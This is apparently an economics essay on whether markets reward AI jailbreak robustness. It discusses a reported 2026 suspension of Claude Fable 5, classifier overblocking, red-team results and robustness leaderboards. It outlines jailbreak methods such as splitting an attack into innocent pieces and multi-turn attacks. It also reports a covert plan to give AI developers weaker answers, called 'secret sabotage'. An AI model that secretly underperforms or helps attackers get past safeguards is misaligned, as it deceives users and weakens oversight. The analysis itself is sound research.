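Developers also have more misuse to guard against as their models improve. A model that can't plan a serious cyberattack doesn't need a classifier to stop it from helping with one. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking help from OpenAI's newest chatbot. That is close to the five hours that biological misuse took on the model in his talk, and far longer than the 10 minutes that other harms took. The models and tests differed,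 so the comparison is rough, but it is consistent with developers extending strong protection to new subjects as those subjects become dangerous.

Each new subject can bring its own false positives. If each subject added refusals equal to 0.05% of traffic, eight subjects would add 0.4%, slightly more than the increase from the chemical weapons classifier alone in 2025. The burden could grow faster, because some dangerous subjects are also common. Few people need detailed help with nerve agents, but many programmers look for security flaws in their own software, and their requests can look exactly like a hacker's. A classifier that costs less to run doesn't remove that ambiguity, and Claude Fable 5 was still blocking harmless requests months after Anthropic published its less expensive design.

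Falling costs have therefore changed the conflict but not ended it. The developer pays much less to check each conversation, but it has more kinds of conversation to worry about, and its customers' lost work makes up a growing share of the cost. Robustness would be cheap for a firm that ignored those losses, but it may still be expensive for one that fears losing customers to a less careful rival, especially in cybersecurity.

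## The Claude Fable 5 suspension

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards so broad that they diverted most biology questions to a weaker model, and users complained that it blocked too much. Three days later the US government forced the model off the market because researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic then faced pressure both to block more and to block less, and over the next three months it did some of each.

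### A launch with most of biology blocked

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 alongside Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic says the model finds and exploits weaknesses in software better than all but the most skilled people. It therefore limited Mythos 5 to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a program for organizations that defend important software, but let anyone use Fable 5. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards, as it later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

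Fable 5's safety classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train a rival model on its answers. When a classifier flagged a request, the system told the user and passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. At launch, Anthropic said that more than 95% of sessions had no such fallback, but a biologist could have seen one in nearly every session. Anthropic diverted most biology and chemistry requests so that it could release the model safely as soon as possible, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks, and admitted that this hurt it with customers.

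Anthropic explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier. Anthropic was in a hurry, as the race argument predicts, but it saved time by inconveniencing its users rather than by leaving the model easier to misuse. The safeguards also had a commercial purpose, because Anthropic had said it wouldn't offer a model this capable to the public without them. The profit from a general release can justify hiring many engineers to work on safeguards.

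Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, thought the safeguards blocked too much and called them "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

Within hours, a separate dispute began over a limit that users couldn't see. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that, according to a paragraph in the model's 319-page safety document, Fable 5 would quietly give weaker answers to people doing advanced AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers were furious, including some who usually side with the company. Dean Ball called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it would strengthen the suspicion that AI companies use safety as an excuse to shut out competitors.

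Anthropic apologized and decided to make the limit visible, but didn't promise to remove it. The limit applied to ordinary requests from honest researchers, so the dispute wasn't about robustness. But it probably made the other safeguards harder to defend, because users who know that a company has secretly weakened some answers have less reason to believe that it blocks others only for safety.

### Off the market in three days

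On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to warn that the new models could be jailbroken, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) describes Amazon as Anthropic's largest investor, with $13 billion committed, its main cloud provider, and a competitor. It isn't clear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative or because the government asked for its opinion. Amazon reportedly shared its findings with Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

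The two sides disagree about what happened next. Officials said they spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or take the model down, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with Anthropic's position said the company got 90 minutes' notice and hadn't heard of any threat to national security beforehand. Anthropic also says the government had explicitly approved the release.

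Both accounts could be largely true. Amodei knew about the complaint, because he argued in several calls with senior officials that Amazon had found only a narrow bypass. But the officials may not have told him that they considered the complaint a matter of national security.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a US government export control order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that if the government treated every developer this way, new releases would essentially stop, because no developer's safeguards are perfect.

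The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the order.

### What the bypass gave away

Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, which the safeguards should have prevented. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic tested other models on the same material. It says several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same weaknesses. It also says every model it tested, even its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere.

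This is Anthropic's own account, and the company had an obvious interest in making the bypass look minor. The best outside support comes from Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, who believed she was the only outside expert to have read Amazon's report. She called the government's order misguided and considered the behavior normal defensive work. She also thought that no one could meaningfully fix it, and that trying would only make the model less useful to defenders. Anthropic had chosen to show her the report and ask for her opinion, but other security experts also disputed Amazon's alarm, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

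A safeguard can fail without letting anything dangerous through because Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block a band of probably harmless requests, which the company calls its safety margin. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 for plainly harmless to 100 for plainly dangerous, and the requests that Anthropic most wants to stop all score at least 70. A threshold of 70 would catch them if nobody disguised them. If a good disguise can lower a score by 20 points, the threshold has to be 50, and the system will also block every harmless request that scores between 50 and 70.

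Suppose someone disguises a request that would have scored 55 so that it scores 45 and gets through. They have evaded the classifier, but only to get help that Anthropic already considered probably harmless. Anthropic says that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June were roughly of this kind.

Anthropic had made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. If a tester gets the model to do a harmless task that the classifiers normally block, the tester can report it as a jailbreak. A cautious developer may therefore be embarrassed by more reports than a careless one. If Anthropic had allowed Fable 5 to look for ordinary weaknesses in code, Amazon's researchers would have had much less to report.

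### The repair

Anthropic trained a new classifier aimed at the behavior in Amazon's report, and says it blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. That figure doesn't show how well the classifier would stop a different technique. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during everyday coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already found the model too restrictive at launch.

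If weaker models could do everything the bypass allowed, this repair prevented almost no harm, while programmers lost some of their work to false positives. The repair may still have been a sensible way to get the model back on sale. But it probably did society more harm than good, which makes it a real example of the filter for embarrassing requests in the earlier table.

Anthropic also reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the versions of the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards that other officials had treated as a national security threat.

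### Fewer false positives by September

On August 7, Anthropic announced that it had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% across its products. It had revised the classifier's constitution, with comments from internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. People could now ask Fable 5 about their lab results or symptoms with much less risk of a fallback, and doctors could get more help with clinical work.

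Users with the most demanding questions still met fallbacks. Fable 5 continued to divert requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that this prevented professional biologists and drug developers from using it for their research. It planned to give vetted researchers separate access. Anthropic kept these blocks although they annoyed paying customers and mostly protected people who weren't customers. That counts against the view that developers neglect harm to outsiders, at least when the harm could be catastrophic.

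Claude Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions and that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The biology figure is probably the August improvement counted again, since Fable 5.1 has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. According to MacRumors (2026), the 60% figure refers to false positives for users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

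Fewer interventions don't necessarily mean fewer false positives. In Fable 5.1's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic explained that the model lets everyone look for weaknesses in source code, the form of a program that its authors write and edit. It still blocks the search for weaknesses in finished programs whose source code the user may not have, because attackers do this more often than defenders. Fable 5.1 therefore allows some requests that Fable 5 blocked on purpose, so interventions would have fallen even if the classifier were no better at telling good requests from bad.

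The newly allowed work is also close to what Amazon's researchers had gotten Fable 5 to do. Less than three months after the government pulled the model over such behavior, Anthropic was offering this kind of work to all users. This suggests that the crude blocking was a stopgap and not just a way to protect the brand.

Customers were probably part of the reason. Joseph Perla, who runs a company that routes requests to AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. A routing company may benefit when customers spread their work over several models, so his remark is only weak evidence of how many were leaving.

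The remaining safeguards still make Fable 5.1 less useful. Logan Kelly reports on the blog of the software company Waxell that Fable 5.1 scores 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, while the less restricted Mythos 5.1 scores 60.9%. Both use the same underlying model, so the safeguards probably account for most of the 5-point difference. Fable 5.1 also blocks more defensive coding than Anthropic's less capable Claude Opus 5 does.

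### Was protection kept?

Anthropic's own tests suggest that it cut false positives in Fable 5.1 without making the model easier to jailbreak than Fable 5 in cybersecurity. Just raising the classifiers' thresholds would have made jailbreaking easier. In the tests, an automated attacker tried to get each model to carry out tasks such as encrypting a victim's files or stealing data. The attacker could make up to 400 calls to the model, and rewind the conversation and try something else whenever the safeguards blocked it. Over eight runs per model, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

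Anthropic also hired outside testers. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, but found no universal jailbreak and couldn't build a complete, working attack with Fable 5.1 alone. It reported 11 possible breaks. In 10 of them, the testers split an attack into innocent-looking pieces, and in four of those they got a working attack after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. A classifier can't easily stop this, because no single request shows what the user is trying to do. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as much without Fable 5.1.

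Another firm, 10a Labs, tried over 6,700 prompts without getting anything it could turn into a weapon. A third, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker to ask 200 harmful or borderline questions and got useful answers to two, both borderline.

These results are encouraging, but they come from testers who worked with Anthropic, and Anthropic published them. FAR.AI's leaderboard is more independent, but its estimate is for the older Fable 5.

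The evidence on biology is thinner. Anthropic said it had checked that the August classifier would still generally catch dangerous requests, but that is less informative than a measured rate of successful attacks before and after the change. The biggest reduction in blocking was therefore in the subject where a mistake could do the most harm and outsiders have the least evidence. However, most of the newly allowed questions were about things like symptoms and schoolwork, and Anthropic kept the blocks on the most dangerous fields.

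Fable 5.1 may be slightly less robust than Fable 5 on less serious subjects. When Anthropic tested the models through its programming interface, without the classifiers or any extra instructions, Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to 5.3% of harmful requests, compared with 3.1% for Fable 5. Opus 5 also did better than Fable 5.1, and most of the difference between those two models involved illegal drugs. Anthropic grades this test strictly, and many of the answers it marked as harmful discouraged drug use. On Claude.ai, the company's consumer website, standing safety instructions reduced the rate to about 0.5% for both Fable models.

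### What a firm would learn from this

The suspension penalized Anthropic for a jailbreak, but it is weak evidence that the market will provide robustness. No customer or court imposed the penalty, and several factors that had little to do with the danger made it larger. Anthropic could have kept its American users if it had been able to check nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig told AI companies to consider whether they need such checks, which would reduce the next penalty without making any model more robust. The administration had also quarrelled with Anthropic for months, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. The Decoder reported that the White House wanted to send a message.

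The government's decision is easier to defend given what officials knew at the time. A narrow bypass can be the first sign of a wider one, and they had little time to find out whether this one was. They also reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had already used the same method, though Anthropic disputed this and said nobody had raised it in their discussions. A pause of a few days to check could have been reasonable even if the bypass turned out to be minor. A 19-day suspension is harder to justify if other models on the market could already find the same weaknesses.

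The direct loss may also have been smaller than the headlines suggested. If the invented firm with $10 billion in revenue earned 20% of it from the suspended model, nineteen days without those sales would cost about $104 million in revenue, or $52 million in profit at a 50% margin. The loss would be smaller if some customers switched to the firm's other models. The $300 million safeguard from the earlier example would have to prevent about six such suspensions a year to pay for itself this way. Lost trust could cost much more, particularly for a company that had just filed confidentially to go public.

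A penalty encourages robustness only if robustness makes the penalty less likely. Suppose a suspension costs a firm $200 million, including lost business from customers who never come back. Each year, the firm has a 2% chance of a serious jailbreak that would lead to a suspension. If officials also suspend the firm over minor bypasses, these add a 10% chance. The table shows how much the firm would expect to save each year by taking each of three steps, ignoring the small chance of two suspensions in one year.

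| What the firm does | Only serious jailbreaks lead to suspension | Minor bypasses can too |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the chance of a serious jailbreak from 2% to 0.5% | $3m | $3m |
| Blocks more harmless requests, which halves the risk from minor bypasses | $0 | $10m |
| Halves the chance that officials hear about any bypass | $2m | $12m |

When officials react to minor bypasses, the firm's expected losses from suspensions rise from $4 million to $24 million a year, but preventing serious jailbreaks saves it no more than before. The added losses give the firm an incentive only to overblock and be secretive.

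Anthropic's response partly followed the better lesson. It set up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock, invited outside researchers to submit them, and promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards. It also began work with Amazon and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which could help officials ignore trivial ones. But the suspension can't explain the largest investment in robustness we know of here, the doubling of safeguard staff, because that came before the launch. The new classifier in June was an example of the second row of the table, though Anthropic had partly undone it by September.

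There is less sign that Anthropic became more secretive, since it published a long account of the affair and opened new ways to report problems. But other companies may conclude that disclosure is risky. Anthropic had said at launch that it probably couldn't prevent every universal jailbreak, and that the UK's AI Security Institute had already made progress toward one. An administration official then complained to Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. This accusation would have been harder to make if Anthropic had kept quiet about the model's weaknesses, and might never have arisen if it had discouraged outsiders from testing the model.

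## Whether customers can see robustness and reward it

If a developer doesn't disclose its model's weaknesses, customers have to guess how robust the model is. The market argument depends on customers being able to do better than guess. R, the extra profit from a safeguard in the earlier formula, can be large only if buyers can tell a robust model from a fragile one and will pay more for the robust one.

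### The market for lemons

George Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained how a market can break down when buyers can't judge quality. The owner of a used car knows whether it is good or bad (a lemon), but a buyer doesn't, so buyers will pay only what an average used car is worth. Some owners of good cars won't sell at that price. The average car on the market then gets worse, buyers offer less, and more owners of good cars decide not to sell. In the extreme case nobody trades, even though plenty of buyers would pay a fair price for a car they knew was good.

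Suppose customers would pay $40 a month for a robust AI model and $25 for a fragile one, and robustness raises the provider's cost from $20 to $30. Robustness is worth $15 to each customer and costs $10. But if customers can't tell the models apart and only a fifth of them are robust, they will pay $28 for any model, and the robust providers lose $2 on every customer. If half the models are robust, customers will pay $32.50 and every provider makes money, but each robust provider could make $10 more per customer by quietly dropping its safeguards.

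Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher, applied the idea to software in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). A software company may say its product is secure, and may even believe it, but customers who can't check have no reason to pay extra. Anderson added that the first company to win many users often keeps them, so it makes commercial sense to release a product early and fix its security later.

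An outside test would help, but it has to be very accurate. Suppose half the models are robust, a test labels each model correctly with probability q, and customers base what they will pay on the label. A robust provider then earns, on average, 15(2q − 1)² dollars a month more per customer than a fragile one.

| Chance that the test is right | Extra revenue from robustness | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
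| 50% | $0 | $10 |
| 75% | $3.75 | $10 |
| 90% | $9.60 | $10 |
| 95% | $12.15 | $10 |

The expression is squared because test errors hurt a robust provider in two ways. Its model fails the test more often, and customers pay less for a model that passes because they know that fragile models sometimes pass too. In this example, the test has to be right about 91% of the time for robustness to cover its cost.

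### What a score tells a buyer

Published robustness tests may not be very reliable. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual collections of harmful prompts contain only 100 to 500 examples. If a jailbreak works on 75 of 150 prompts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 58%.

Small technical choices also affect measured robustness. Beyer and colleagues ran the same attack on the same small model several times, changing details such as the format of the prompts and the precision of the model's arithmetic. The attack succeeded between 71% and 85% of the time, but only 47% when they left out the standing instructions that normally come before a conversation. A customer who sees 71% for one model in one paper and 85% for another model in a different paper may be comparing equally robust models.

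A good score can also mean that the attack was weak. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) notes that automated attacks on language models still did worse than skilled people, which suggests that tests based on them overestimate robustness. Many tests also use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and these judges are often only slightly more accurate than random guessing. Some tests count a model as broken if it reproduces copyrighted text, although its developer may never have tried to prevent this.

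The type of attack can change which model looks best. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), researchers at the technology company Cisco attacked 15 commercial models with single messages and then with conversations in which the attacker could rephrase and try again. Anthropic's Claude models did best against single messages, with attack success rates in the low single digits, but attacks succeeded 11% to 16% of the time in conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly against single messages but best in conversations, where about 8% of attacks succeeded. The success rate against Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% with single messages to 73% in conversations.

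Even a customer who knows which model they are using may not know how robust it is. Conversational attacks succeeded against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast 88% of the time in its default mode and roughly half as often with reasoning switched on. The Cisco researchers didn't find this kind of difference in any public benchmark or model card they reviewed. Cisco sells security products and benefits if customers worry, but that doesn't explain why the order of the models changed.

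A model's reported failure rate also depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. If an attack has a 5% chance of working each time and the attempts are independent, it will work at least once in ten attempts about 40% of the time. A developer could honestly report either 5% or 40% for the same model. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025), summarizing the *International AI Safety Report*, put the success rate of prompt injection at about 50% when attackers get ten tries.

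Developers publish results for prompt injection, but they don't use the same tests. The technology news site VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents in 2026. Anthropic's document for Claude Opus 4.8 reported results from a benchmark built by the testing company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute, an automated attacker, and Anthropic's own browser test with 129 environments. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 reported results from an internal test of connectors, which link a model to a user's other software. Meta had no such document for a closed model.

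VentureBeat's headline figure was that attackers hijacked Anthropic's browser agent 31% of the time before its safeguards engaged. A customer can't compare that figure with a rival's without knowing whether the rival tested its model with or without safeguards. The company that publishes the most detail may also give the press the most alarming number to quote.

Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that developers keep much of their testing to themselves. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, most developers exclude jailbreaks from their programs for disclosing security flaws, so outsiders who find one may have nowhere to report it. The program Anthropic set up after the Fable 5 suspension is more open. Researchers can publish their findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic,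 and can warn other developers whose models have the same weakness. But the program pays nothing and covers only cybersecurity.

### Comparisons by outsiders

Public competitions avoid some of these problems, because many people attack many models under the same rules. In a competition that Gray Swan ran with the AI Security Institute in the spring of 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models, and about 62,000 of the attempts (3.4%) worked. The organizers kept the models anonymous while the competition ran (Gray Swan 2025), so during that time buyers could see that AI agents were breakable but not which ones to avoid.

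A later competition asked participants to hijack an agent without its user noticing. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reported that 464 people launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and that every model failed at least some of the time. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes co-wrote the resulting paper (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The competition is especially relevant to the lemons problem because customers who don't notice hijackings can't learn from experience how robust a model is.

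By the end of 2026, buyers also had rankings that named the models. For its July leaderboard, FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly known jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks per model. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. A dollar cost is easier for a buyer to interpret than a success rate because it already accounts for the number of attempts an attacker needs.

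On December 1, Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which publishes results on 17 tests. Models differ widely in how well they resist prompt injection. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Argon succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time, and that Anthropic's models did almost as well. The rate for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

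The technical choices that Beyer and colleagues studied moved scores by tens of points at most, so they can't explain the difference between 2% and 94%. A buyer can probably use the tracker to avoid the worst models. It is less useful for choosing between two models that score 2.3% and 2.5%, so the lemons problem may remain among the leading models even if the rankings solve it for the rest.

Google's results fit the view that robustness depends on who is harmed. Its models were the best at resisting prompt injection, which mostly protects Google's own customers, but one of them was easy to jailbreak. The comparison is loose because FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gray Swan tested Gemini 4, and Google may have improved its defenses against jailbreaks in between. Anthropic's models resisted both kinds of attack well.

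Buyers also have to decide which tester to trust. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026) found that each of eight leading models failed most of 147 prompt-injection scenarios drawn from office work. The test comes from Alice, a security company that also sells protection. A manager who compares its result with the 2.3% on the Gray Swan tracker will find it hard to decide whether to let an agent read the company's email. Both results could be accurate, because the tests used different models and attacks.

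Gray Swan also has conflicts of interest. It sells services to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. The company says it pays for its public tests itself and keeps full control of what it publishes. Nvidia helped develop 12 of the tracker's tests, yet one of its models had the worst result for prompt injection, which is some reassurance.

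Industry bodies are working on something more like a certificate. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, tested 39 models and found that every one behaved less safely under jailbreak attacks than in ordinary use. The test was a draft, but its designers want it to supply evidence for companies that follow ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Many purchasing departments ask suppliers for certificates, even though they would never read a leaderboard.

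### How serious is a jailbreak?

Rankings don't measure how much harm each jailbreak could do, and the lack of an agreed measure made the Fable 5 dispute harder to settle. Two weeks after the suspension, the think tank CNAS (2026) wrote that the exact severity of the weakness was still contested. On June 30, Anthropic proposed four criteria for judging severity, and within days it followed with a draft scale for cybersecurity.

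The first criterion, capability gain, is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. Breadth is the number of different attacks the jailbreak helps with. Ease of weaponization measures how little work the attacker must still do, and discoverability measures how easily the attacker could learn the technique. In Anthropic's draft, the scores add up to a level between CJS-0 and CJS-4, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level but not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores.

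Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had let a model find the flaw before anyone else could, but one that gets a model to find it today would rate CJS-0, because every scanner already detects it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has since published a very similar scale. It scores each criterion from zero to three and combines the scores into a rating from low to critical. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the forum was taking comments until December 21 and advised against relying on the scale in the meantime. Six months after Anthropic's proposal, the industry's common scale was still a draft.

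Measuring severity against what is already available makes sense for deciding how quickly to respond. If Anthropic is right that Amazon's bypass gave attackers nothing new, the bypass would probably rate CJS-0, and a scale like this might have avoided the suspension. Anthropic had an interest in proposing a scale with that result, but the reasoning is sound.

But the same rule lets a careless developer lower the rating of everyone else's jailbreaks. FAR.AI needed only $24 to find a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks on Grok 4.5. If that jailbreak gives attackers some kind of help, a jailbreak of another model that gives the same help adds little and gets a low rating. Every developer could then report only minor jailbreaks while the public was badly protected. Buyers therefore still need a measure of how hard each model is to break. The scale rates jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks,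 so it is also of little use to a bank worried about prompt injection.

### Who pays the auditors?

Most people trust a company's accounts because an auditor has checked them, and the same could work for robustness. But Anderson pointed out in 2001 that if a software company chooses and pays the firm that evaluates its security, it will look for one with a reputation for being lenient.

Public money doesn't automatically solve the problem. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) models a market in which auditors decide whether to invest in good testing methods, and AI companies see that choice before deciding how careful to be. The government can't tell good auditors from bad ones. A good auditor loses 1 unit of money on each company it audits because good methods are expensive, while a bad one breaks even and catches nothing.

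Rewarding auditors for catching unsafe behavior fails because it ignores the main benefit of a good auditor, which is that companies behave better in the first place. Suppose the government pays an auditor 2 units each time it catches unsafe behavior. If companies know that the auditor is good, they behave safely, so the auditor catches nobody, receives nothing and loses 1 unit. Auditors therefore have no reason to invest in good methods, and companies have no reason to fear them.

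Bova recommends paying every auditor unless there is evidence that it missed something it should have caught. With a payment of 2 units, a good auditor ends up with 1. If the government discovers a bad auditor's failure 60% of the time, the bad auditor expects only 0.8, so it would do better to invest in becoming a good one. This only works if the government can discover failures, and stricter audits can slow companies down when the danger is small. The benefits were weaker in simulations where about ten companies dominated the market instead of 50, which is a concern because so few companies build the most advanced models.

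A bounty for jailbreaks has much the same weakness as a reward for catching unsafe behavior. As a model gets harder to break, skilled attackers earn less from trying and may spend their time elsewhere. If nobody claims the bounty for six months, the reason may be that the model is very robust or that no skilled attackers are trying. A developer could reduce this ambiguity by paying some testers for their time, as Anthropic did with the outside firms that tested Fable 5.1.

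### What businesses pay for

Some businesses spend money on robustness, though not always with the company that supplies their model. Forbes reports that Gray Swan has 20 large business customers and has raised $40 million at a valuation of $200 million. One of its products, Cygnal, monitors a model's inputs and outputs and blocks harmful answers and unauthorized actions.

This is good evidence that customers value protection, but it supports the market argument less than it seems to. If a bank buys a filter from Gray Swan, the provider of the underlying model doesn't receive the money. The bank also has less reason to pay extra for a robust model, because the filter already blocks some of the attacks that a robust model would resist. And the filter protects only the bank, so it doesn't stop a criminal from jailbreaking the same model through his own account.

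Security worries seem to make some companies more careful. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, produced with the consulting firm Accenture, 64% of respondents said their organization had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before using them, up from 37% a year earlier. In December 2025 the research firm Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers for now, partly because of prompt injection.

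Neither source shows how many sales a developer loses because its model is easy to hijack. A company with an assessment process may still approve everything, and Gartner's clients may have ignored its advice. Much of the other material for business buyers comes from companies that sell protection, such as Cisco and Alice, and it measures how models behave, not whether customers delay a purchase or change provider. It is plausible that prompt injection holds back the use of agents, but none of this evidence measures the size of the effect.

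Large customers could make robustness matter more by requiring a minimum level of it. FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with its leaderboard, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require it in public procurement. The standard covers only known attacks that some developers already defend against, so a developer that fails it can't claim that nobody knows how to stop them. A minimum is also useful when tests are imperfect, because they can easily identify a model that breaks for $58 even if they can't show which of two leading models is safer.

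### What chatbot users prefer

Ordinary users see the drawbacks of safeguards much more clearly than the benefits. Stefan Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied nearly 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where a user sends the same prompt to two unnamed models and picks the better answer. A model that refused for ethical reasons won far less often than one that answered normally, and less often than one that said it was technically unable to help.

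Users penalized refusals less when the request was highly sensitive, for example because it involved something illegal, and when the model explained its refusal in some detail. The votes were on models that are now old. Today's systems often fall back to a slightly weaker model instead of refusing, and users will probably mind that less than getting no answer.

The votes also don't measure most of the benefits of robustness. Someone who asks for help with a cover letter never sees the fraud that a safeguard prevented last week, so she can't credit the model for it. The person who wanted help with the fraud can vote too, and will presumably prefer the model that gave it. Pasch's results show that refusals can lose a developer users, as the race argument requires, but not that people would choose a fragile model if they could see both its refusals and its failures.

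### The spread of DeepSeek

If customers cared a lot about robustness, we would expect a fragile model to struggle to attract them. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks.

Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow malicious instructions unrelated to the user's task. When a common jailbreaking technique was used, the same model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The center is an American agency evaluating a Chinese competitor, so its results should be read with some caution, but the differences are too large to be explained by the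 choice of prompts alone.

Downloads of DeepSeek's models had still risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025, according to the center's own report. Those downloads came before the evaluation, so they don't show that people read the results and ignored them. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, because a student who tries a model once on a laptop counts as much as a company that runs it for a million customers.

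DeepSeek's models also had attractions unrelated to robustness. Anyone could download them, run them privately and modify them, and many people believed they were cheaper. A customer may care about robustness and still choose a fragile model. Suppose a company processes 10 million documents a year, 10 of which contain a prompt injection, and each successful hijacking costs it $20,000. The attacks succeed 5% of the time against a robust model and 60% of the time against a fragile one.

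| | Robust model | Fragile model |
|---|---|---|
| Successful hijackings per year | 0.5 | 6 |
| Expected loss | $10,000 | $120,000 |

Robustness is worth $110,000 a year to this company. It should choose the fragile model if that saves $200,000 in fees, and the robust one if the saving is only $50,000. An observer who saw only the first choice might wrongly conclude that the company didn't care about robustness.

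Price can't fully explain DeepSeek's popularity, because the center calculated that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. The advantages of open weights may be part of the explanation, and many users may not have known which model was cheaper. Availability also mattered. Microsoft, which competes with DeepSeek, estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek was most popular in China and in countries such as Russia, Belarus and Cuba, where people have trouble getting American services. The choice of DeepSeek by users in these countries is almost no evidence of how much they value robustness.

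A better comparison would use models that are equally capable, cost the same and are available on the same terms. The four closed models that FAR.AI tested are probably the closest we have, but they also differ in price and ability. DeepSeek's popularity is good evidence that a fragile model can spread quickly, but much weaker evidence that customers are indifferent to robustness.

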